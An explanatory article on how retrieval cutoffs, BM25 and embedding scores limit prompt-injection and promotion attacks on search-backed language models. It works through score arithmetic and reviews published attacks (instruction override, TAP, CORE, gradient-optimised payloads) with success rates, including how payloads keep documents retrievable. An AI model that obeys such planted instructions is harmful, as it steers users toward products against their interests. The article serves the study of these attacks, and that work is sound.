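# Adversarial document edits and first-stage retrieval: how match to the query limits injection attacks

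## How a document reaches a language model's answer

A search-backed language model answers a question by searching a collection of documents and writing a reply from the results. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model use material that wasn't in its training data, such as newer documents or private files. Amazon's shopping assistant (Rufus until May 2026, now Alexa for Shopping) uses RAG to draw on newspapers and magazines for questions about products and trends. In *SAGEO Arena*, a test environment for web search, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give another example, Microsoft's Copilot, which relies on Bing results.

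The people who write those documents often have a stake in the answer. A seller writes the listing for their own blender, and anyone can put up a web page or send an email that an assistant will later search. An author can therefore try to steer the model by wording the text so that the answer favours a product, or by hiding instructions in the text. Much of the research on such edits is about what the model does once it has the document. But the model gets the document only if a search system selects it for the user's question, and the search system scores the edited text.

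### One query, three stages

A shopper might type "quiet blender that crushes ice" into an assistant with a catalogue of a million products. The catalogue is the corpus, the whole collection the system can search. A language model can't process a million listings for every question, so the system narrows them down in stages.

First-stage retrieval searches the whole corpus using little computation and eliminates most documents, leaving a set of candidates for the later stages. The component that runs it, the retriever, usually relies on one of two methods. BM25 is a scoring formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, adjusting for each word's rarity and the document's length. Under BM25, a listing for a "silent smoothie maker" gets no credit for the query words "quiet" and "blender". A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into vectors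 (long lists of numbers, also called embeddings) and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so a dense retriever may still find the listing.

Each method misses documents that the other finds. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a search for an error code. A dense retriever may return pages about error codes in general and miss the page with the exact code, which BM25 would find. Many systems therefore use hybrid retrieval, which runs both methods and merges their rankings. They also tend to split long documents into passages of a few hundred words or less and score each passage separately. Kim and colleagues give a web page the rank of its best passage, so one high-ranking passage is enough for the whole page to rank highly.

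The second stage is a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retrieved candidates. The retriever is fast because the system builds the word index and computes the document vectors before a query arrives. A reranker has to process the query and the candidate's text at question time, which gives a finer judgement of the match but takes much more computation. In its Azure AI Search documentation, Microsoft calls it "prohibitive" to use its reranker as the first stage. Some rerankers are language models prompted to rank the candidates by relevance, so hidden instructions can act on them as well as on the model that writes the answer.

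In the last stage, a language model called the generator writes the answer from the few documents it receives. For the blender query, it might recommend three products.

The cutoff is the number of top-ranked documents that one stage passes to the next. In *Azure AI Search*, a Microsoft blog post on search quality, Alec Berntson (2023) says that the first stage typically returns around 50 results and the generator typically receives three to five. Cutoffs differ a good deal in other pipelines. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a product-search pipeline with much tighter cutoffs, whose generator then names three products.

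| Pipeline | Candidates passed to the reranker | Texts passed to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Berntson (typical values) | about 50 | 3 to 5 |
| Anthropic | 150 | 20 |
| Kim and colleagues (web search) | 100 | 10 |
| Yin and colleagues (product search) | 10 | 5 |

Because of cutoffs, a small change in score can determine whether a document reaches the later stages. If an edit pushes the blender listing from rank 8 to rank 14, a system that reranks 50 candidates keeps the listing, but one that reranks ten drops it, and the later stages cannot bring it back. Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* states that the reranker works on the top 50 results and cannot run the query again over the whole corpus.

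Some newer systems search more than once. In what Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, a language model breaks the question into smaller queries and can run a second search if the first results look poor. A document that missed the cutoff for "quiet blender that crushes ice" might then be retrieved for "blender noise level". But each search has its own cutoff, and the document still has to match whatever query the system sends.

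### Who changes which document, and why

The blender's seller already has a listing that ranks somewhere for the query, say tenth. An edit can move the listing up, leave it where it is or drop it from the results, so the natural measure of the edit's effect is the change from the original rank. Yin and colleagues study this situation by replacing the text of products chosen from known places in the unedited ranking. Kim and colleagues do something similar with web pages that had reached the generator before the edit.

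An outsider who adds a new document has no existing search rank to preserve or improve. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, consider an attacker who can insert one item into a corpus, such as an email in a company's mail system, but cannot see the rest of it. The item has to outrank genuine documents about the subject of the query. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, let the attacker add several texts for each target question, which helps because one retrieved text may be enough to sway the answer.

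Retrieval rates for edited documents and added documents are not comparable. When nine in ten edited listings stay within the cutoff, this may be in large part because their original text already matched the query. An added document containing only hidden instructions has no such text to help it get retrieved.

Attackers also differ in what they want. Some want promotion, which means getting an item shown, recommended or cited. Researchers call editing web content for this purpose generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimisation, and it ranges from honest rewriting for clarity to manipulation. Zou and colleagues describe a similar attacker, who wants the model to give a false answer to a particular question and so uses the document to promote a claim instead of a product.

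In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in outside content that a language model reads while doing a user's task, hoping that the model will treat them as commands. The instructions might tell an email assistant to send private files to a stranger. A seller can also use this method for promotion, by hiding an instruction to recommend a blender. But text promoting a blender fits a query about blenders more naturally than a command to send files fits any query, because the command has no connection to anything the user is likely to search for.

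Both aims appear on the real web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. They classed 1,521 as attempts to manipulate reputation, including 1,040 that promoted some content or product, and only 13 as attempts to extract data. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Several thousand more were defensive, such as notices against reuse of personal information. These counts don't measure whether a retriever ever selected any of those pages for a user's question.

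### Frozen-context and end-to-end tests

To test quickly whether an edit gets the blender into the answer, a researcher can run the search once on the clean catalogue, keep the list of candidates, replace the original listing with the edited one in the same position, and ask the generator for a recommendation. Yin and colleagues call this a frozen-context test. The edit cannot make the listing lose its place, because the researcher has fixed that place in advance.

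In an end-to-end test, the researcher puts the edited listing back into the catalogue, re-indexes it so that its word counts and vector match the new text, and runs the retriever, reranker and generator again. The retriever ranks the listing against every other product, so the listing may reach the generator in a different position, alongside different listings, or not at all.

Kim and colleagues find that earlier GEO benchmarks start from a fixed set of candidate documents. Chang and colleagues criticize injection research for similar shortcuts. Experimenters put the malicious text in the user's latest email and have the user ask about the latest email, build a corpus around a single malicious text, or require the user's query to contain special words that the attacker chose.

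The complaint is fair, though it can be overstated. An assistant that opens the latest email on request performs no relevance search, so a test that skips retrieval represents that use accurately. Frozen-context tests also isolate the generator, which is appropriate for measuring how well a model resists a document it has already received. A reader would be wrong, however, to take the resulting success rate as the chance that the attack works on a searched corpus.

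### The chain of conditions

A document can affect the answer only if the generator receives it, and the generator receives it only if the retriever ranks it within the cutoff. Yin and colleagues write this as a chain of implications in which a successful attack implies exposure to the generator, and exposure implies retrieval survival. An edited document survives retrieval for a query if it still ranks within the cutoff, and across many edited documents, retrieval survival is the share that do. Zou and colleagues had earlier stated a two-link version, with a "retrieval condition" and a "generation condition" for each malicious text. More recently, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, defined the attacker's goal at the generation stage as a probability conditional on retrieval.

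Because each step requires the one before it, the overall chance of success is exactly a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{survival}) \times P(\text{exposure} \mid \text{survival}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{exposure})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The probabilities are best read as shares over many queries and documents, since a retriever with a fixed index normally returns the same list for the same query every time. Without a reranker, the retriever's cutoff directly determines exposure, and the middle factor is 1.

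Suppose that, before any edit, a group of listings has a 0.9 chance of retrieval survival, a 0.5 chance of reaching the generator once retrieved, and a 0.2 chance of being recommended once there. The overall chance of a recommendation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9%. The sellers then add a payload, the part of an edit meant to influence the language model. It raises the last factor from 0.2 to 0.8 but halves retrieval survival to 0.45. Assuming for simplicity that the middle factor is unchanged, the overall chance becomes 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18, or 18%.

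The edit doubled the sellers' chances, from 9% to 18%. A test that handed every edited listing to the generator might still have reported 80%, more than four times the true figure. If the probability of surviving retrieval had fallen to 0.225, their overall chance would have been back at 9%, and at any lower probability the edit would have hurt them.

Multiplying a success rate from a frozen-context test by a retrieval rate from somewhere else can give a wrong end-to-end estimate. The formula's last factor concerns only the documents that reached the generator. Those may match the query better than the ones that dropped out, and they may sit in different positions from the ones the frozen test assigned. The formula also covers only influence that comes through the document. A generator can name a famous blender from its training data, or because another page mentions it, without having received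 the edited listing, so a test that only checks for a product's name in the answer needs a comparison with the unedited case.

### Why an edit can help at the end and hurt at the start

The example assumed that retrieval survival was halved, and there is reason to expect losses of that kind. An attacker writes a payload for the generator, but the retriever also scores it as part of the document. Neither BM25 nor an embedding model carries out instructions. BM25 treats a command to recommend this blender above all others as extra words, which make the document longer and mostly don't appear in the query. A dense retriever represents the whole passage as one fixed-length vector, and Berntson warns that important nuance can get lost when a long passage covers several topics. This effect is generally called dilution, which is the fall in a document's match to a query when someone adds unrelated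 text to it.

An edit can also strengthen the match, for instance by adding words that shoppers use. However, Zou and colleagues point out that a text identical to the user's question would be very easy to retrieve but might do nothing to produce the answer the attacker wants. They therefore build the malicious text from two parts, one for the retriever and one for the generator, and Chang and colleagues use a different form of the same approach. The retriever still scores both parts together, so the first part must make up for any amount by which the second weakens the match.

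## How an edit changes BM25 and embedding scores

How much a payload weakens a document's match depends on how the retriever computes the score. BM25 uses a short formula, so we can calculate the effect of an edit exactly. A dense retriever computes scores with a neural network, so simple arithmetic can only estimate the effect.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 scores a document $D$ for a query $Q$ by adding up one term for each query word $t$:

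$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length in words, and $L$ is the average document length in the corpus. The search engine's operator sets $k_1$ and $b$, commonly to 1.2 and 0.75.

The first factor, idf (inverse document frequency), is the rarity weight. A usual version, for a corpus of $N$ documents of which $n_t$ contain the word, is

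$$\text{idf}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

A word found in 12% of documents gets a weight of about 2, a word found in 5% gets about 3, and a word found in 2% gets about 4.

The fraction limits how much repeating a term raises the score. In a document of average length, with $k_1=1.2$, it equals 1 for a single occurrence, 1.375 for two, 1.57 for three and 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches 2.2. This flattening is called saturation. A seller who writes "blender" fifty times gains little over one who writes it five times. A lower $k_1$ makes the curve flatten sooner.

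The setting $b$ controls length normalisation. Long documents contain more words of every kind, so two mentions of "blender" in 1,000 words are weaker evidence than two mentions in 100. With $b=1$, BM25 scales the count down in full proportion to length, and with $b=0$ it ignores length. Most operators choose a value in between, because a long document may be wordy or may cover more material.

BM25 doesn't use word order or position, so a payload has the same effect on a page's score wherever it appears.

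### A listing under BM25

Suppose a shopper searches for "quiet glass blender", and the rarity weights are 2 for "glass", 3 for "quiet" and 4 for "blender". A seller's listing uses each query word twice and has 100 words, the corpus average. With $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, the fraction is 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 1.375 for every query word. The rarity weights add up to 9, so the listing scores 9 × 1.375 = 12.38.

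The seller now adds a 60-word payload that contains no query words. The listing becomes 1.6 times the average length, so the bracket in the formula rises from 1 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.45. The fraction falls to 4.4 / (2 + 1.2 × 1.45) = 1.176, which lowers the score to 10.59. If the seller also pastes in the query once, the listing grows to 163 words, but each query word now occurs three times and the score is 12.46.

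Suppose the seller's only change to the original listing is to replace both occurrences of "blender" with "liquidiser". The word "blender" then contributes nothing to the BM25 score, which drops to 5 × 1.375 = 6.88.

| Version of the listing | Words | BM25 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 12.38 | |
| 60 unrelated words added | 160 | 10.59 | −14% |
| 60 unrelated words and one copy of the query added | 163 | 12.46 | +1% |
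| Both uses of the rarest query word replaced | 100 | 6.88 | −44% |

Losing a query word lowers the score far more than dilution does here. The seller would have to add about 284 unrelated words to the original listing to lower its score as much as replacing both uses of "blender" with the synonym does. Replacing one use lowers the score by 1.5 points, and replacing the other lowers it by 4 more. A rewrite that a human reader would call harmless can therefore lower a listing's score more than a long block of instructions does.

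In this example, adding one copy of the three-word query raises the listing's score by more than the 60-word payload lowers it. Without a listing, the payload alone would score zero, but adding one copy of the query makes a 63-word document that scores 10.61, about the same as the seller's diluted listing.

These figures hold the rarity weights and the average length constant. One edit in a large corpus barely changes either, though if thousands of sellers added "quiet" to their listings, the word would lose weight for all of them. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hold the same statistics constant when they add documents to a corpus in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. For each query on one collection of 3,633 documents, they added five texts that copied the query in full, either with or without a payload after it. They measured ranking quality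 with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The payload changed nDCG@10 by only 0.004 under BM25, but by 0.045 under latent semantic analysis, an older method of turning texts into vectors. This suggests that vector methods are more sensitive to what else a document contains.

### Cosine similarity and pooling

A dense retriever usually compares a query vector $q$ with a document vector $d$ by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

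$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

The encoder, the neural network that produces the vectors, first computes one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). It then reduces these to a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. Some encoders average the token vectors, which is called mean pooling. Others use the vector of one special token at the start or end of the text. That vector contains information from the other tokens through attention, the transformer mechanism that determines how much each token draws on each of the others.

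Both kinds of pooling behave roughly like a weighted average of the sentences in the text, according to Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*. For an exact, equal-weight average of $k$ sentence vectors of length 1, they prove that

$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

where $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between pairs of sentences, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ is the average distance from the pooled vector to the sentences. The more the sentences differ from each other, the further the pooled vector lies from them on average. To see whether this holds when an encoder reads the joined text, they took groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, some consecutive and some drawn at random, and encoded each group as one text with the model bge-large. The two distances rose together, with a rank correlation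 of 0.88.

### Mixing a page with a payload

The averaging model gives a simple estimate of dilution in a dense retriever. Let $p$, $a$ and $q$ be the vectors of the original page, the payload and the query, all of length 1, and let $w$ be the payload's share of the average. The similarity between the query and the edited page is then

$$\frac{(1-w)\,(p\cdot q)+w\,(a\cdot q)}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2+w^2+2w(1-w)\,(a\cdot p)}}$$

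Suppose the page has a similarity of 0.80 with the query, and the payload has a similarity of 0.10 with both the query and the page. At a payload weight of 30%, the numerator is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59 and the denominator is 0.789, so the edited page's similarity with the query is about 0.75.

| Payload's weight in the average | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
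| 30% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.61 |
| 70% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

A small payload barely lowers the page's cosine similarity to the query, but the losses accelerate as the payload grows. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, but cosine similarity ignores length. The loss depends only on how far the payload turns the page's vector away from the query, and a small payload hardly turns it. The 60-word payload from the BM25 example makes up 37.5% of the edited listing. If its weight in the average equaled its share of the words, the similarity would be 0.71.

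The edited page's score depends on the payload's subject as well as its size. Text praising the blender might have a similarity of 0.60 with the query and 0.70 with the page. At a payload weight of 50%, the edited page would then score 0.76, compared with 0.61 with the unrelated payload.

### Where real encoders depart from the average

An encoder processes the page and the payload together, so words in the payload can alter the vectors of words in the page. Averaging separate vectors for the page and the payload therefore only approximates the vector of the edited page. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, measured how much this matters by rebuilding document vectors from the vectors of their sentences. The best-fitting weighted sums accounted for 88% of the variation on average, and for between 75% and 99% depending on the model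 and dataset, so averaging is a fair first estimate. But Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to each document afterwards, and an author planning an edit doesn't know them.

The weight of a passage in the document's vector depends on its position. Lee and colleagues inserted placeholder Latin into documents and compared each new vector with the original. When the filler made up a fifth of the text and came at the end, the similarity was 0.963 in models with absolute position embeddings, which give each position in the text its own vector. This is close to the 0.97 that the averaging model predicts for a 20% weight, if filler and document have a similarity of 0.10. When the same filler came at the beginning, the similarity was 0.885, as if the filler's weight were about 36%. The gap was larger in models that encode position by rotating the token vectors (0.968 at the end and 0.819 at the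 beginning), and there was almost none in models that use ALiBi, a third method (0.999 and 0.981). The experiment measured how far the document's vector moved, not how far it moved away from a particular query.

Search quality also depends on where the relevant text sits in a passage. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2026) tests this with passages of 500 to 1,024 words and questions about the beginning, middle or end of each passage. With the encoder bge-m3, nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100 was 88.8 for questions about the beginning, 78.4 for the middle and 71.9 for the end. These results suggest that a payload at the top of a page both takes the most influential position and pushes the relevant text into a weaker one. The same experiment included a method close to the averaging model, which encodes each segment separately and averages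 the results. Its scores were much more even, at 73.7, 77.6 and 72.8, but 15 points lower for the beginning.

The beginning of a document counts for more in its embedding partly because of attention. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and shuffled their order. Whichever article came first was best represented in the document's vector. In an encoder that pools through a start token, that token attended most to the earliest part of the text. But the first article also dominated in an encoder with mean pooling, so averaging token vectors equally doesn't ensure that each part of the text is equally represented.

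A retriever's preference for text in a particular position seems to depend more on its training data than on the design of its encoder. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight language models as retrievers on sets of examples in which the relevant text was always at the beginning, always in the middle or always at the end. All eight came to favour the position they had seen in training. Common training sets put the relevant text early, which would explain why most retrievers favour beginnings. However, *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten encoders and found that one, NV-Embed-v2, favoured the ends of documents. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses can't be sure where a payload would lower the page's rank the least.

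Position matters less in short texts. Zeng and colleagues found that each encoder's score at its worst position was, on average, 18% below its score at its best position for documents of up to 512 tokens, and 41% below for documents of 1,537 to 2,048 tokens. Many systems split pages into passages near the short end of that range, so the large position effects in long documents may not apply to those passages.

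Researchers disagree somewhat about how much length itself hurts retrieval. All ten encoders that Zeng and colleagues compared found relevant documents less reliably as the documents got longer. Gao and colleagues argue that the main cause is the variety of topics in a long text, and that more text on the same subject does little harm. However, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) found that retrievers scored a single sentence containing the answer higher than the same sentence followed by more of the article it came from. In the paper's example, the extra sentences are about the same television episode as the first. The retrievers tested are older models, but the result is a reason to doubt that on-topic padding is harmless.

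Fayyaz and colleagues also found that dense retrievers score literal matches higher. A document that spelled a name as the query did scored higher than one with a variant spelling, although both contained the answer. Replacing a query word with a synonym can therefore lower a listing's score in dense retrieval too, though the loss should usually be smaller than under BM25, where the synonym adds nothing to the score.

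Every encoder also has a maximum input length, which ranges from 512 to about 32,000 tokens among the models that Yu and colleagues trained. Many systems cut off text over the limit, usually from the end. If a seller puts a 100-token payload in front of a 480-token page and the limit is 512, the last 68 tokens of the page no longer contribute to its vector. A payload that lies entirely beyond the limit also has no effect on the vector.

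The figures of 0.80 and 0.10 mean different things under different encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of comments from two political forums had an average similarity of 0.11 under one encoder (mpnet) and 0.52 under another (BGE). The BGE average also depended on text length. It was 0.45 when they cut the same 20,000 comments to ten words each, and 0.61 at 150 words.

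In the mixture example, a high baseline makes the page's score fall much less. If both of the payload's similarities are 0.52 instead of 0.10, the page scores 0.80 with a 30% payload and 0.76 with a 50% payload. This doesn't make such an encoder safer for the seller, because the scores of competing pages are likely to be close together too, and a small fall can then lower the page by many ranks.

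### Splitting pages into passages

When a system splits pages into passages, the payload dilutes only the passage it lands in. For example, a 60-word payload added to a 600-word page about the blender makes up 9% of the words. If the retriever encodes the whole page as one vector, the similarity stays at 0.80 under the averaging model. If the system instead cuts pages into 100-word passages and the payload lands in the one that best matches the query, it fills 60% of that passage, and the similarity falls to 0.50. If the payload lands in another passage, the best passage keeps its 0.80.

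In that last case the page stays in the results, but the payload may not reach the generator. Some systems pass on only the passages they retrieved, so the passage containing the payload must itself rank within the cutoff. Others use the passages to find pages and then pass on a larger part of each page, which may include text that didn't affect its rank. A test that reports only whether the page stayed in the results doesn't show whether the payload reached the generator.

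Splitting pages into passages can also spread the effects of an edit. If a system cuts pages at fixed lengths, adding 60 words near the top shifts every later boundary. Two sentences that together answered the query may then end up in different passages, and both passages may score lower even though the author changed neither sentence.

In the web-search environment that Kim and colleagues built, every passage carries the page's title, description, headings and structured data, and the retriever scores these fields separately from the passage text. A title that contains the query words raises the score of every passage on the page, including one that is mostly payload. Extra words in the body don't lower the title's score, because each field has its own BM25 index.

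### The score to beat

A lower score does no harm unless another document overtakes the edited one and pushes it past the cutoff. For a cutoff of $K$, the condition for survival is

$$s(D')>s_K$$

where $s(D')$ is the edited document's score and $s_K$ is the $K$th-highest score among all the other documents. Chang and colleagues use a condition of this kind for an attacker's new document, and it applies equally to an edited one.

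Suppose the payload lowers the blender listing's score from 0.80 to 0.75 and the retriever passes on 50 candidates. The listing stays if the 50th-best competitor scores 0.70, but drops out if that competitor scores 0.78. A page about an unusual product has few competitors, so it can stay among the candidates even after heavy dilution, while a page in a crowded category may drop out after losing a few hundredths of a point. This is one reason a survival rate measured in one catalogue doesn't transfer directly to another.

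A listing can also drop out without being edited, because the threshold $s_K$ rises if rival sellers add query words to their own listings. An outsider who adds a document doesn't know what score to beat, so Chang and colleagues search for text that maximizes similarity within a fixed length.

### Combining the two scores

A hybrid retriever has to turn a BM25 score and a cosine similarity into one ranking. One way is a weighted sum:

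$$S(D)=\alpha\,\hat{s}_{\text{dense}}(D)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{s}_{\text{BM25}}(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The hats mark scores that the system has put on a common scale, because BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit and would otherwise outweigh the cosines. A simple method sets the lowest score among the candidates to 0 and the highest to 1.

This rescaling can magnify a small drop in score. Suppose the candidates' BM25 scores run from 5 to 15 and their cosine similarities from 0.60 to 0.90. The 60-word payload lowered the listing's BM25 score from 12.38 to 10.59 and, by the averaging model, its cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.71. After rescaling, the BM25 score falls from 0.74 to 0.56 and the cosine similarity from 0.67 to 0.37. With equal weights, the combined score drops from 0.70 to 0.46, and most of that drop comes from the 0.09 change in cosine similarity.

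The other usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, which discards the scores and adds up the ranks in inverted form:

$$\text{RRF}(D)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{\kappa+\text{rank}_r(D)}$$

The sum runs over the rankings $r$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the top ranks from dominating the sum. Sung and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 60, fuse the top 100 results from each of two retrievers and keep the best 50. Kim and colleagues use the same formula to combine the BM25 rankings of the separate fields of a page.

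Suppose a listing ranks tenth under both BM25 and a dense retriever, for a fused score of 1/70 + 1/70 = 0.0286. The seller adds a payload with one copy of the query, and the listing stays tenth under BM25 but falls to 40th in the dense ranking. Its fused score drops to 1/70 + 1/100 = 0.0243, slightly below the score of a page ranked 22nd in both lists. If the system keeps 50 candidates, the listing is probably still among them.

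If the payload pushes the listing out of the dense list, its score is only the 1/70 from its tenth place in BM25, the same as a page ranked 80th in both lists. Whether it then makes the top 50 depends on how much the two lists overlap. If they share few documents, most competitors also have a rank in only one list, and tenth place in BM25 can be enough. If the lists are nearly the same, dozens of pages with middling ranks in both will finish ahead of it.

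## Seven promotion attacks tested in a full product-search pipeline

The formulas show how an edit shifts a listing's score, but how often that shift makes the listing lose its place depends on real queries and competitors. Yin and colleagues measured this for seven published attacks, each of which adds a payload to a product listing to get the product recommended. Earlier tests gave the edited listing directly to a language model, and the highest reported success rates were above 80%. Yin and colleagues put a retriever and a reranker before the language model, and the seven attacks succeeded 23% of the time on average for products that started in tenth place.

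### Three ways to write a payload

The simplest attack uses the same block of instructions for every product. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, wrote two versions for language models that rank documents. The first replaces the ranking task with a different task. The second redefines relevance so that the document containing the instruction counts as the most relevant, regardless of its other content. Yin and colleagues test the second version and call it an instruction override attack (IOA). It requires no access to the target model, and its text contains nothing about the product or what the shopper wants.

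In a second family of attacks, a language model writes the payload and improves it by trial and error. The attacker must be able to submit edited listings and see the resulting recommendations. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) to generate several payloads, keep the ones that put the product highest in the answer, and produce variations of those. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, which starts from a single draft that argues for the product. CORE attaches the draft to the listing, checks how the model now ranks the product, and revises the draft until the ranking is close to the one the attacker wants. CORE-reason produces something like a buying guide whose reasoning leads to the product,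 and CORE-review produces something like a customer's account of having bought it.

Gradient attacks require the target model's weights. A program starts with placeholder tokens and swaps them one at a time. It uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output, to find swaps that make the model more likely to name the product first. Yin and colleagues test three of these attacks. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) introduced the first, STS (strategic text sequence), whose output is often gibberish. SRP, from *StealthRank* (2025), and RAF, from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), also optimise for readable text, so that the payload looks less suspicious.

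### What the first tests assumed

Kumar and Lakkaraju gave the model Llama-2 a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended one machine, which cost $199. When they added the payload to that machine's listing, the model recommended it first in most runs. When they also shuffled the list, a payload optimised for one fixed order improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs. Optimising the payload over many orders made it more reliable.

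Qian and colleagues used sets of four documents and added the instruction to one that the model had not ranked first. In the version that Yin and colleagues later tested, the edited document ranked first about 29% of the time with the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B and over 99% with GPT-4.1-mini. Jin and colleagues collected lists of ten products from Amazon's search and tried to promote the last product in each. Their best strategy put it in the top three 86.6% of the time and in first place 80.3%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without the payload, none of these products reached the top five.

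These are all frozen-context results, and most of the papers acknowledge it. Kumar and Lakkaraju state that they assume the system retrieves the target product. Jin and colleagues treat retrieval as fixed, and *StealthRank* describes an attack on a list that the search engine has already retrieved. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) inserted fluent linking sentences into documents to raise their rank under a neural reranker. They note in their limitations section that such an attack works only if the document is among the top retrieval results.

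Pfrommer and colleagues reasoned that an edited page similar enough to the original would still match the same queries, and they report preliminary evidence that their payloads don't significantly alter a page's embedding. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't measure whether edited pages survive first-stage retrieval, which also depends on how closely competing pages match the query.

### Building the pipeline

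Yin and colleagues used Amazon's ESCI dataset, in which human annotators labelled products for each shopping query as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products and drew a separate sample of 200 for each of two retrievers, BM25 and the dense model bge-large. Only 55 queries appear in both samples. The text of each listing was its title and bullet points.

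Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator, with cutoffs of ten and five products and three final recommendations. The researchers chose it partly because it ranks well and is easy to manipulate. They also optimised the gradient attacks on its weights, which favoured those attacks. A few months earlier, the same group had tested fixed instructions on many rerankers in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Larger models were generally more vulnerable, while encoder-decoder models, an older design that includes Google's Flan-T5, were much more resistant. The reranking results might therefore be quite different with another model. The fixed instruction would survive retrieval just as well, because its wording is the same whichever language model the system uses.

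For each query, Yin and colleagues attacked the product at rank 6 of the unedited ranking, just outside the five that the generator receives, and the product at rank 10, the last one that the reranker receives. The four relevance labels are equally common among the rank-10 targets, so half of those targets are complements or irrelevant products, compared with about a fifth of all labelled products. Many of the simulated sellers were therefore promoting something the shopper hadn't asked for.

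Each attack then went through a frozen-context test and an end-to-end test. The frozen-context test kept the edited listing in a fixed slot in the list of ten, but it also ran a separate reranker, which the original tests lacked. An attack counted as a success if the product's title appeared among the three recommendations.

### Results for products in tenth place

Each cell in the table gives two percentages of the 200 products, first under BM25 and then under the dense retriever. Exposure means reaching one of the generator's five places.

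| Attack | Retrieval survival | Exposure | Success end to end | Success in frozen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction (IOA) | 50.5 / 68.0 | 15.5 / 25.5 | 12.0 / 17.5 | 41.0 / 46.0 |
| CORE-review | 89.5 / 95.0 | 61.0 / 61.5 | 46.5 / 47.0 | 51.5 / 58.5 |
| CORE-reason | 91.0 / 98.5 | 62.5 / 72.5 | 48.0 / 59.0 | 44.5 / 54.5 |
| TAP | 89.5 / 87.0 | 40.5 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 41.0 | 57.0 / 56.5 |
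| SRP | 74.0 / 79.5 | 3.0 / 6.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| RAF | 78.0 / 75.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| STS | 66.5 / 76.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 0.5 |
| Average | 77.0 / 82.8 | 26.8 / 31.3 | 21.4 / 24.0 | 28.5 / 31.5 |

Averaged over all attacks and both retrievers, 79.9% of edited listings survived retrieval, so about one in five never reached the reranker. The fixed instruction had the lowest survival rate, which Yin and colleagues attribute to dilution. Payloads that a language model had written to promote the product survived in 87% to 98.5% of cases. These payloads are about the product, so they tend to contain words and ideas that also fit the query.

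CORE-reason was the only one of the stronger attacks to succeed more often end to end than in the frozen test. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its text, which repeats the shopper's query several times and so makes the listing match the query better. The explanation is plausible, but the improvement at rank 10 is small, at seven more products out of 200 under BM25 and nine more under the dense retriever. They didn't test a version of the attack without the repeated query.

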